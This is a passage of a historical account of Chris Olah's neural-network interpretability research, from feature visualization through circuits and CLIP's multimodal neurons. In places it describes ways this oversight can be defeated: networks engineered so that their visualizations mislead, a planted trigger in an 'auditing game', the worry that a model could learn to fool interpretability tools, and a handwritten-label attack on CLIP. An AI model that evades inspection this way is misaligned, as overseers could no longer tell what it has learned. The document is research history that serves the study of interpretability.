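Each row of C is a group of channels that tend to fire together, and the matching column of S shows where in the photograph the group is active. With six groups, S holds 196 × 6 numbers and C holds 6 × 512, or 4,248 in total. A person can look at six pictures, one per group, with a map of where each applies. But the groups fit only this photograph, so the computer has to work them out again for the next one.

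The researchers chose InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why. An interface that works on this network might therefore work less well on others. They also described neurons that respond to mixtures such as cats and cars, for which a single picture is a misleading label. They suggested that people might one day train networks using feedback on how a network reaches its answers, but warned that a network might then learn to fool its trainers by looking right in the interface.

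### Lucid and the notebooks

Google released Lucid, the software library behind the pictures, on the day the article came out. It grew out of Mordvintsev's earlier code, and he, Olah and Schubert wrote most of it. Unlike the DeepDream notebook, Lucid's notebooks ran in a web browser with nothing to install, so a reader could recreate a diagram from the article by pressing a button. The group also supplied ready-made pictures of every InceptionV1 channel, since making a set takes a few hours on a graphics processor. By August 2018 more than 6,000 people had opened notebooks linked from Distill articles, about 3% of those articles' readers.

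The release also made it easier for outsiders to check the group's claims, because anyone could now make the same pictures. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, ran some of the most careful tests.

### Do the pictures help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could use example images to predict how InceptionV1 would respond to a new photograph. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The example images were optimized in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

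The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs, and they were almost four seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. When participants had only a single image as a guide, the scores were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels that looked especially clear than on random ones. This result favoured Olah, because critics had suspected that published examples were unrepresentative.

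The task was easy by design, since one photograph in each pair activated the channel strongly and the other hardly at all. People also had to predict responses to photographs, which may favour photographs as a guide. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose of the method is to explain a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the main argument for optimized images, that they separate causes from coincidences, which the earlier experiment had not tested. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square hid the part that mattered most to the channel's activation in one copy and the part that mattered least in the other. Someone who knew that a channel responded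 to eyes and not to whole dogs should be able to tell which copy still activated it more.

The researchers recruited 323 people online, and each saw only one kind of guide. People who saw optimized images were right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no guide. Photographs scored about the same as optimized images, as did the mixture of the two that Olah's group often used. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%. Some channels were easy to predict and others were close to guessing, and the covering squares may have been too crude for some of them. Even so, the study found no sign of the special causal insight that *Feature Visualization* had given as the reason for optimizing images. The Tübingen researchers had consulted Olah and Schubert on technical details, so errors in reproducing the method probably don't explain the result.

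### Can the pictures be wrong?

People may learn little from a picture that is perfectly accurate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the pictures are accurate at all. They began by building a network that produces false ones. They chose two neurons from the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers (F) and one for donuts (D). They also trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualization. Three added neurons then combine the signals, in effect as follows, where k is a large constant:

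B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

Suppose that k is 100, the donut activation is 4 and the feather activation is 7. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 7 and A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so B is 4, C is 0 and A responds to donuts. A feature visualization of A therefore shows a donut, although A ignores donuts in every photograph. The researchers could make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. When they altered the entire last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

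In another network, ResNet-50, the researchers did this without a classifier. Optimized images usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added neurons that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest value that photographs produce. Feature visualization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 neurons in one layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

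Nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such a trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined unmodified ones. If an optimized image of a cat shows what the cat neuron responds to in photographs, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. They measured how similarly networks process optimized images and photographs, taking the similarity between two photographs of the same category as the maximum. They found that networks process optimized images largely along different paths from photographs, and concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

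The test does not quite support that conclusion. Photographs of cats often have similar backgrounds, such as a sofa or a lawn, and a picture without them would follow a somewhat different path through the network even if it were accurate. The test does show that a convincing picture is not enough to establish how a neuron responds to photographs. The researchers also proved that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, and that using it safely requires knowing a good deal about the network beforehand. This is because a picture shows where a neuron's activation peaks, and two neurons can respond most strongly to the same input but differently to all others.

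Olah relied on the pictures less than this criticism might suggest. In his 2020 talk he called them "variable names" for neurons, easier to remember than a label like 4b:409. He acknowledged that other researchers doubted whether neurons had clear meanings, and said the disagreement was unsurprising in a field with no tradition of evaluating such claims. To check what a neuron did, he wanted to read the weights connecting it to other neurons and see what happened when he changed them.

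## The move to OpenAI and the Clarity team, 2018–2020

Olah left Google for OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, in 2018. The year comes from secondary accounts such as IQ.wiki's biography, because neither company seems to have announced the move and Olah's own site names both employers without dates. Publications suggest he moved after March 2018, when he co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* at Google, and before 6 March 2019. On that day Carter, a Google engineer, wrote on the company's research blog about a paper by himself, Olah and three others, which he described as a collaboration with colleagues at OpenAI. By November 2019 Olah was leading OpenAI's Clarity team.

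His reasons for moving do not seem to be on record. Concern about AI safety may have been one, since he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on research problems in that area. He was at Google when it appeared, though, so he could evidently work on the subject there too.

### Who was on the team

The same six people wrote *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, and are listed as contributors on the page that introduced OpenAI Microscope a month later. They were Olah, two people who had worked with him at Google, and three newcomers.

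| Name | Earlier work with Olah | Evidence from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig Schubert | Co-wrote *Feature Visualization* and the Lucid library | Main contributor to Microscope |
| Shan Carter | Edited Distill with him and co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | At Google in March 2019; main contributor to Microscope in April 2020 |
| Nick Cammarata | None known before 2019, when he commented on the joint paper | Contributor to Microscope |
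| Gabriel Goh | No joint paper known before *Zoom In* | Wrote that he worked "in Clarity at OpenAI"; contributor to Microscope |
| Michael Petrov | No joint paper known before *Zoom In* | Main contributor to Microscope |

Carter therefore probably changed employers between the two dates in the table. Chelsea Voss, another OpenAI researcher, joined the published work with articles in 2021. Mordvintsev, whose experiments had started DeepDream, did not move to OpenAI. ML Anthology lists one more 2018 paper that he wrote with Olah and Schubert, but he appears in the 2019 paper only among the people thanked for feedback.

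### A map of a whole layer

In *Feature Visualization* the Google group had admitted that it did not know which combinations of neurons were worth picturing. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, chose the combinations that photographs actually produce. They compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, and common combinations to words. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already pictured such combinations for one photograph at a time. An activation atlas does it for a million photographs at once:

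1. The computer runs a million random ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 as far as one layer. From each it keeps the activations at a single random position, away from the edges. For a layer with 512 channels, the result is a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. A program called UMAP gives each list a point on a flat sheet, so that similar lists mostly land close together.
3. The researchers draw a grid over the sheet and average the lists that fall into each cell.
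4. Gradient ascent makes a picture for each cell, starting from the average.
5. The computer labels each cell with the category that its activations support most, using the attribution formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

Making a picture of an average required a new objective. If v is the cell's average and h is the list of activations that the image produces, the computer maximizes

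(h · v) × cosⁿ, where cos = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. By itself, it can give a high score to an image that activates one channel strongly and the others weakly. Suppose a layer has only two channels and the average is (3, 4). An image that produces (0, 10) has a dot product of 40, while an image that produces (4.5, 6) has only 37.5, even though its activations are in the same proportion as the average. The cosine is 0.8 for the first image and 1 for the second. With n = 1, their scores become 32 and 37.5, so the search ranks the second image higher.

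The atlas of layer 4c has animal heads in one corner. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which turns into sand, beach and open water. Text is on the opposite side, near a region of people and another of fruit arranged mostly by colour. The people have a uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspected reflected the training photographs. Comparing layers showed features combining. Sand and water are separate in 4c and both support the label "sandbar", while 5b has a single region for the two together. In layer 4d, clusters of windows, cranes and water support the label "fireboat", but the window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly.

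### The baseball and the whale

The atlas also helped Carter and colleagues find mistakes by the network that nobody had known to look for. They compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One cell on the shark side looked partly like a baseball, and its strongest label was "baseball". They guessed that the network used the same detector for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

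They tested the guess by pasting a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network classified the image as a great white shark instead, and as a baseball when they enlarged the ball. They found a similar confusion between snorkellers and scuba divers, where the network seemed to use a detector for steam locomotives to recognize air tanks.

Single examples could have worked by chance, so the researchers tested ten pasted pictures on 1,000 photographs of the relevant category. The label changed to the intended wrong one for about 2 in 5 photographs, and for about half when they could pick the best corner and size for the pasted picture. They also pasted squares of random noise to check that the pictures were not merely covering up the whale.

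This is better evidence than the dumbbell pictures of 2015, because the researchers predicted a specific error from what they saw inside the network and then produced it. But the prediction failed in about half of the photographs even under the best conditions. Carter and colleagues had also picked the clearest comparisons and tested only one network. They acknowledged that computer-designed patches fool networks far more reliably. Theirs were interesting because a person could think of them after looking inside the model.

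An atlas depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network, such as the layout program and the grid size. Averaging can also hide features that share a cell. The researchers tried grouping the activations with standard clustering methods instead, but rejected them because the pictures looked worse. The maps of two layers or two networks can't be lined up, because similar features appear in random places. The researchers also listed a more basic limitation, which is that an atlas shows which combinations of neurons occur but not how simple parts make up complicated ones.

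### The case for interpretability as safety research

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had touched on safety in discussing training networks with human feedback. A much fuller case appeared in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) summarized Olah's thinking after long discussions with him. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, but Olah replied in a comment that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Olah credited many of the ideas to a wider circle around Distill and added that not all of its members would agree with him about safety, so the post is better evidence of his own views than of his team's.

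Olah's most important argument was that interpretability would let developers check a system before releasing it. If they found that it had learned the wrong thing, they could discard it and train another. Researchers had found the arms on the dumbbells by chance, and the Clarity team wanted methods that would find such problems every time. The team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong.

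The game has a known right answer, which is rare in interpretability. But Hubinger limited the argument to systems that are not actively trying to deceive the tools. Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, was still asking how well the auditors had done when he reviewed the post about a year later.

Olah also hoped that people would come to understand networks before building them. Researchers mostly tried changes and kept whatever raised the score on a benchmark. He compared this to people building bridges by piling up wood, who do not notice that they are not calculating the load because they have never seen an engineer do it. In a comment he gave an example from InceptionV1, where neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. A designer who wanted better depth perception might add neurons there. He conceded that someone else had meanwhile added layers more or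 less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got a much better network.

This kind of knowledge could also make AI systems more powerful sooner, which many safety researchers want to avoid. Olah agreed that this was a real drawback but expected the benefits to outweigh it. He thought interpretability was still so far from competing with trial and error that it would benefit safety first, and he said he would be more cautious if it were already speeding up progress. Leading researchers had almost all told him they would care about interpretability if it helped them improve their models, but if it did, he would lose his reason for expecting safety to benefit first.

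He saw two further uses. One was to train networks with feedback on how they reach their answers, which he compared to asking pupils to show their work. The other was to train a network only to make predictions, so that people could study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves. Cammarata named this "microscope AI". Olah gave the example of a linguist who, instead of asking Google Translate for translations, would look inside it for everything it had learned about languages. He doubted that such systems could compete with ones that act on their own.

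Olah wanted a different kind of field, in which many researchers would spend their time recording what networks contain, as biologists catalogue proteins, without having to build a better network each time. He thought neuroscientists and systems biologists would be good recruits because they already knew how to trace connections and had standards of evidence for doing it. Distill was meant to let such people earn academic credit. He also expected the work to attract researchers who could not afford to train the largest models.

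He had motives besides safety, and wrote in the same discussion that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had wondered for almost seven years what goes on inside neural networks, and the first three or so had gone largely into dead ends, including too much attention to methods that flatten activations into two dimensions. The activation atlas, published eight months earlier, uses such a method in one of its steps.

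### From pictures to weights

Auditing a network takes more than a convincing picture of a neuron, since an auditor who misreads the neuron may miss the flaw. Filan made a related objection to Olah's belief that networks would become easier to read as they became more powerful. Olah had noticed that InceptionV1 has clearer concepts than the older and less accurate AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until networks reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would become increasingly alien. Filan replied that the concepts only appeared close to human ones, and that it was hard to be confident about them without knowing how the network constructed them.

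The Clarity team responded by studying the weights, which are the same for every photograph, whereas attribution can change from one to the next. In the atlas, the network appears to recognize fireboats by combining windows, cranes and water, but this is an interpretation supported by estimates of influence. To check it, a researcher would identify the neurons that respond to each part and look at the weights leading from them to the neurons that respond to fireboats. If the weights from the window neurons were negative, the explanation would be wrong.

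The pictures were still needed to label the neurons that the weights connect. The abstract of *Zoom In* announced the shift of focus to the weights, where it locates the "meaningful algorithms". *Transparency and AGI safety*, a later review by an outsider, describes this circuits work as the Clarity team's programme.

The team set itself a demanding standard. Hubinger had compared the goal to turning a network back into readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux operating system's but faithful to the original. When a commenter, Wei Dai, asked what "faithful" meant, Goh answered that a readable version should be able to replace the network without any loss of accuracy. Rounding the weights or deleting ones that made no difference was acceptable, but an approximation that was merely easier to understand was not. Dai suggested starting with a toy network of 100 neurons, and Goh said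 the team was already trying the approach on "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

Filan noted that the early circuits results relied on people inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and he did not expect that to scale to much larger networks. In reply to doubts of this kind, Olah wrote that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on vision models, and many people had thought that understanding them was impossible.

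### OpenAI Microscope

Reading a network's weights means constantly looking up neurons. In April 2020 OpenAI opened Microscope, a website with pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine image networks (OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers). They included InceptionV1, AlexNet and a version of ResNet, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*.

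A visitor chooses a place in a network and then a way of looking at it. Synced (2020) listed four:

- feature visualizations, each made for a single neuron or channel
- DeepDream images
- photographs from the dataset that activate the neuron strongly
- synthetic tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response to a family of artificial images, for example a line drawn at a series of different angles

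The networks and the code for making the pictures were already public. OpenAI added finished images, which can take hundreds of hours to compute on graphics processors, and a permanent link for each neuron. Someone who read that 4c:447 was a car detector could now check the claim in seconds instead of minutes. The links also made clear which network an author meant, since at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. OpenAI encouraged people to reuse the images and, as Analytics India Magazine reported, hoped that neuroscientists would find them useful.

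Microscope drew heavily on work done at Google. InceptionV1 was still the main object of study, and Lucid, which OpenAI now helped to maintain, produced all the pictures. OpenAI wrote that Microscope's quick lookups had been essential in finding unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons that respond where fine detail on one side of an image patch meets a smooth area on the other. The group kept publishing in Distill, where the activation atlas and *Zoom In* appeared, and working with people at other institutions.

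## The circuits thread, 2020–2021

*Zoom In* appeared in Distill on 10 March 2020 as the first article in a series on the internals of InceptionV1. Olah wrote most of the text. In 2018 he had begun trying to explain neurons by their weights, and Goh and Cammarata had since extended the work to more neurons and longer chains of connections. The series, which Distill named the Circuits thread, eventually had nine articles.

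### Three speculative claims

In 1839 the biologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two of them survive in modern biology, but his idea that cells form much as crystals do was badly wrong. Olah and his coauthors took Schwann as their model. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be false, and they made three about neural networks:

1. The basic units of a neural network are features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations. People can study and understand them rigorously.
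2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

A direction is a weighted mixture of the neurons in one layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. The connection between two directions can be calculated from the weights between their neurons. If a feature is half one neuron and half another, and those neurons connect to a neuron in the next layer with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the feature connects to that neuron with a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

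The group offered three worked examples of features and three of circuits, all from InceptionV1. They described their evidence for universality, the claim that different networks learn similar things, as anecdotal.

### Short articles and a public channel

Distill asked for short articles, each on a single circuit or a small family of neurons, and invited experts in neighbouring fields to publish criticism alongside them. Such narrow subjects would have been unusual for an ordinary machine learning paper. InceptionV1 suited this approach because it has only around 10,000 distinct neurons, counting each channel as one, so a group could hope to study them one by one.

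Anyone could join the discussion in a public Slack channel. In his 2020 talk, Olah said the channel had more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about 10, from several institutions, were doing research on circuits. By January 2021 it had more than 600, according to *Curve Circuits* (2021), the sixth article in the thread, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues.

The group compared its work to early microscopy. By its account, scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery was qualitative, and the group thought interpretability researchers worried too much about their own work being qualitative.

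The comparison is encouraging, but it gives no way to tell a good explanation of a neuron from a bad one. *Zoom In* acknowledged that the field had no agreed standard. Some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether the methods helped users, like the later experiments in Tübingen. *Zoom In* proposed the standard of natural science, under which researchers make claims about a particular network that an experiment could show to be false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. The paper conceded that a testable claim about a few neurons covers far less than a claim about how the whole network behaves.

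### Seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

The thread's main test case was a family of ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to curves. Researchers widely agreed that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for things like ears or faces. Curves lie somewhere in between. They are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input that a researcher can trace every connection back to the pixels.

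Each neuron responds most to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at one particular orientation. The group listed seven kinds of evidence for this, and argued that the same seven could test claims about other neurons:

1. **Feature visualization.** Gradient ascent on these neurons reliably produces pictures of curves.
2. **Photographs.** The ImageNet images that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Images that activate it moderately contain flatter or slightly turned curves.
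3. **Drawn curves.** The neurons respond as predicted to artificial curves with various orientations, radii and backgrounds, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. **Rotation.** When someone gradually rotates a photograph that activates one neuron, its activation fades and that of the next neuron in the family rises.
5. **Construction.** The weights leading into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
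6. **Use.** The later neurons that depend on it respond to circles, spirals and other curved things.
7. **Reimplementation.** A person who sets the weights by hand, following the supposed method, gets neurons that behave similarly.

The tests with photographs, drawings and rotation come from research on animal vision. The tests of how a feature is built, how it is used and whether it can be reimplemented require access to all the weights, which neuroscientists studying a brain do not have.

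In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran tests that do not need the network's weights. For neuron 3b:379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Almost all of the strongest activations came from images he had labelled as curves.

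However, the neuron does not fire on about 89% of the image patches in the dataset, and when it does fire, it usually fires weakly. The clear cases could therefore be a small and unrepresentative part of what it does. To address this, the group weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 500 on one patch in 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 on one patch in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

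The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves of the right kind. The group blamed labelling errors and noise that made the neuron misfire. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages, and attribution maps revealed faint curves that he had missed. The maps are weak support for that explanation. They show whatever the active neurons in the layer below respond to, and many of those neurons detect curves and lines, so the maps might show something curved whether or not the image contained a curve. Having a second person label the same images would have been a better check.

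The drawn curves gave cleaner results. Some raised a neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. But some barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius shifted the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the detectors are fragile, a problem they had already seen in edge detectors in the network's second layer.

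They also found that the ten neurons do not cover every orientation evenly. There are two large gaps and some smaller ones, partly filled by neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, to InceptionV1's early layers. Some neurons that nobody had been able to interpret turned out to contribute to interpretable features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that the features sparse autoencoders find fill most of the gaps between curve detectors, but that each covers only a narrow range of orientations. It instead used a method that looks for small groups of directions, and found that a single group covered all the orientations continuously. On this interpretation, the network does represent curves, as the circuits researchers had said, but the ten neurons sample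 one continuous quantity at scattered points.

### From edges to curves

The remaining evidence is in the weights. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, summarized the construction that *Curve Circuits* describes. Early neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The network combines them into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and small-curve detectors. In layer 3b it combines the lines and small curves into the full curve detectors.

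In the last step, a 3b neuron takes input from a window of layer 3a measuring 5 by 5 positions, so each 3a channel connects to it through 25 weights. Consider a 3b neuron that responds to arches, such as the top of a wheel. Its weights from the 3a neuron for small arches are positive at the positions that trace out an arch, and zero or slightly negative around them. Its weights from the 3a neuron for upside-down arches are negative along the same path. Ignoring all other inputs, the sum before the network replaces negative values with zero is

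z = Σ w₁(x, y) · a₁(x, y) + Σ w₂(x, y) · a₂(x, y) + b

where a₁ is the activation of the small-arch neuron at position (x, y), a₂ is that of the upside-down-arch neuron, the w's are the weights and b is the bias.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the path has five positions, with weights of 1 from the small-arch neuron and −1 from the other, and that b is −4. The top of a wheel activates the small-arch neuron at 2 in all five positions, so z = 10 − 4 = 6 and the detector fires. A small bump activates it at 2 in only one position, so z = 2 − 4 = −2 and the detector outputs zero. A texture full of small curves facing both ways activates both neurons at 2 in every position, so z = 10 − 10 − 4 = −4 and the detector again outputs zero. Without the negative weights, z would be 6 for this texture, the same as for the wheel.

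If a 3a neuron's preferred angle differs slightly from the 3b neuron's, the weights between them are often stronger on the side of the curve that the 3a neuron matches better. The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation that the 3b neuron detects, a property the group called equivariance. Shah estimated that equivariance cut the amount a person had to understand by a factor of about 50, because one explanation covers every rotated copy.

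This account is simplified. Many inputs to these neurons first pass through one of the module's single-position filters. The group multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the step between them that sets negative values to zero. The neurons also have many smaller weights whose purpose the group did not know, though it found no sign that they give the neurons a second function.

### Setting the weights by hand

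Critics of interpretability often point out that people can invent a plausible explanation of weights after looking at them. A harder test is to build the detectors from the explanation alone. Olah wrote a short Python program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons in five layers of a blank network, without copying the originals. The program followed the sequence from edges to lines to curves. *Curve Circuits* then compared these artificial neurons with InceptionV1's on the same drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations.

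This is the strongest result in the thread, because a wrong account of the main computation would probably not have produced working curve detectors, and someone else could repeat the test. But Shah noted that the artificial detectors did not cope with varied colours and textures as the originals do, so the parts that Olah left out matter for real photographs. *Curve Circuits* also compared responses to drawings, a less demanding test than Goh's 2019 standard that a readable version should be able to replace the network. Olah did say on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021 (*Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*) that researchers could insert hand-written weights into a network in place of the part they understood.

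### Dog heads facing left and right

The thread's example of a circuit more elaborate than the curve detectors is a set of neurons that recognizes dogs' heads and spans four layers. In three of those layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, neurons in one pathway inhibit the corresponding neurons in the other. A final set of neurons takes positive input from both pathways, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way.

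The weights also encode position. For example, neurons that respond to a head joined to a neck take positive input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. The group was surprised that training had produced this solution, because checking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement could be enough. They acknowledged that some connections bypass the two pathways.

In his talk, Olah described one direct test of the circuit. When the group removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

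### Cars among the dog detectors

Olah also estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The figure is the group's own judgement, and while some neurons had a whole article written about them, others got only a few minutes' attention. In the same talk, Olah said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network completely.

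Much of the difficulty was in the later layers, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The group called such neurons polysemantic. Their standard example was 4e:55, the neuron from *Feature Visualization*, which responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The group did not think the neuron was detecting a subtle feature that cats and cars share, because the pictures clearly showed separate whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

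Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. A positive weight might mean that wheels are evidence for cars, or that snouts are evidence for dogs, and a researcher cannot tell which from the weight alone.

The thread's third circuit suggested where some of these neurons come from. The car detector in layer 4c has weights that favour wheels at the bottom of the image patch and car windows at the top. The group expected to find another car neuron in the next layer, but the car detector connected to several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Training had produced a neuron specific to cars, then spread the car feature across neurons already used for something else, which the group called superposition.

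"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) proposed that networks store features in overlapping directions because this takes fewer neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these directions to store extra features, at the expense of some interference between them. The interference matters little if the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs.

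Suppose a layer has four dog neurons, each for a different kind of dog, and a photograph of one dog activates only one of them, at 3. A car in the photograph raises all four activations by 1. A later car neuron could add up the four activations and subtract 3, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 for a car and 3 − 3 = 0 for a dog. Another neuron could recognize the first kind of dog by subtracting the average of the other three activations from the first, which gives 3 for that dog and 0 for a car. But if a photograph shows both that dog and a car, the four activations are 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the car neuron outputs 4 instead of 1.

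The evidence for superposition in 2020 was thin. The car circuit makes it less likely that the network mixed cars and dogs because it could not tell them apart, since 4c contains a separate car neuron. But it does not show that the network mixed them to save neurons. The group offered that explanation as a belief, and the mathematical account came only in 2022, after Olah had moved to Anthropic. In 2026 Cammarata, who had helped write *Zoom In*, argued that the explanation was mistaken.

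The group hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one whose neurons each had a single meaning, or to train networks that did not mix meanings at all. In his talk, Olah also asked how common polysemantic neurons are, how to detect them without a person inspecting each one, and whether some features go unnoticed because they are always a small part of many neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later gave the number of polysemantic neurons as the reason the original circuit analysis had been less effective in the later layers.

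### Do other networks learn the same features?

The group had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image classifiers, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet. Some of the same early features also formed in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

Similar-looking neurons are not enough to establish universality. A fur detector and a dog-body detector fire on many of the same photographs, so comparing their activations might suggest that they are the same feature. *Zoom In* said that a proper test would require finding matching features across several layers of several networks, then showing that the weights between them have the same structure, which the group had not done. In 2021 Olah was more confident, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast that different networks were "literally learning the same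 weights". He also said that the later layers differ more. Networks trained on scenes develop neurons for the angle at which a building is seen, and they lack the dog neurons.

Some later evidence supports universality in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a circuit in which line detectors combine into curve detectors, which then combine with line detectors to form a more complex curve detector. Vision transformers do not use InceptionV1's stack of convolutions, so a shared design cannot explain the similarity. There was also evidence against universality. Olah said in 2020 that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed mostly not to learn features with a recognizable meaning, and he did not know why.

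The group argued that circuits research could survive without universality but would have to be done differently. If universality holds strongly, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it for each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few networks that matter to society and start again whenever those changed. Olah often compared this to anatomy, which would be dull if no two animals had the same organs.

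### Multimodal neurons

In March 2021 Goh and others published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in Distill. It examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's early layers resembled those of other image networks, but its last layers contained neurons much more abstract than any the group had found in InceptionV1.

One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to an image of the word "spider" and to other characters from the films and comics. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this resembled a well-known finding that some neurons in people's brains respond both to pictures of an actress such as Halle Berry and to her written name. Another CLIP neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Olah's most abstract example was a mental health neuron, which responds to anxious faces, words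 such as "depression" and the names of medicines. About 5% of the last layer concerned geography, which he said he would never have predicted.

Olah thought the work on CLIP was relevant to safety because the group had found things nobody was looking for. Researchers checking a model for bias usually consider race and gender, but CLIP also had neurons for pregnancy, parenthood, physical disability and nearly every other trait that US law protects from discrimination. Shah's summary mentions a neuron for immigration that responded to Latin America and one for terrorism that responded to the Middle East. Olah did not want to delete such neurons, because a model has to recognize an insult before it can object to it.

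The group used what it had learned to fool the model. CLIP correctly labelled a photograph of an apple as a Granny Smith, but when someone attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, CLIP labelled it an iPod with near certainty. Shah cautioned in the Alignment Newsletter against concluding that CLIP had mistaken the apple for an iPod, because the test required it to complete a caption from a fixed list of category names and both objects were, in a sense, in the picture. A reader, Gwern Branwen, pointed him to experiments in which more carefully worded captions greatly reduced the error, and Shah accepted that CLIP could recognize an apple with a label on it.

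*Multimodal Neurons* relies mostly on feature visualizations and on images that activate each neuron, the first two of the seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors. Nobody had traced the Spider-Man neuron back through the weights or rebuilt it by hand. The group also could not explain some of CLIP's abilities. For instance, CLIP can often recognize a photograph of San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no sign of a computation such as "California" plus "city".

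### What sceptics said, and the replies

When the thread began, several published studies had cast doubt on the idea that single neurons have clear meanings. *Zoom In* grouped them by conclusion. Some suggested that image networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to see. Others found that neurons with clear meanings mattered less to a network than other neurons, or that researchers had misread neurons whose meanings seemed clear.

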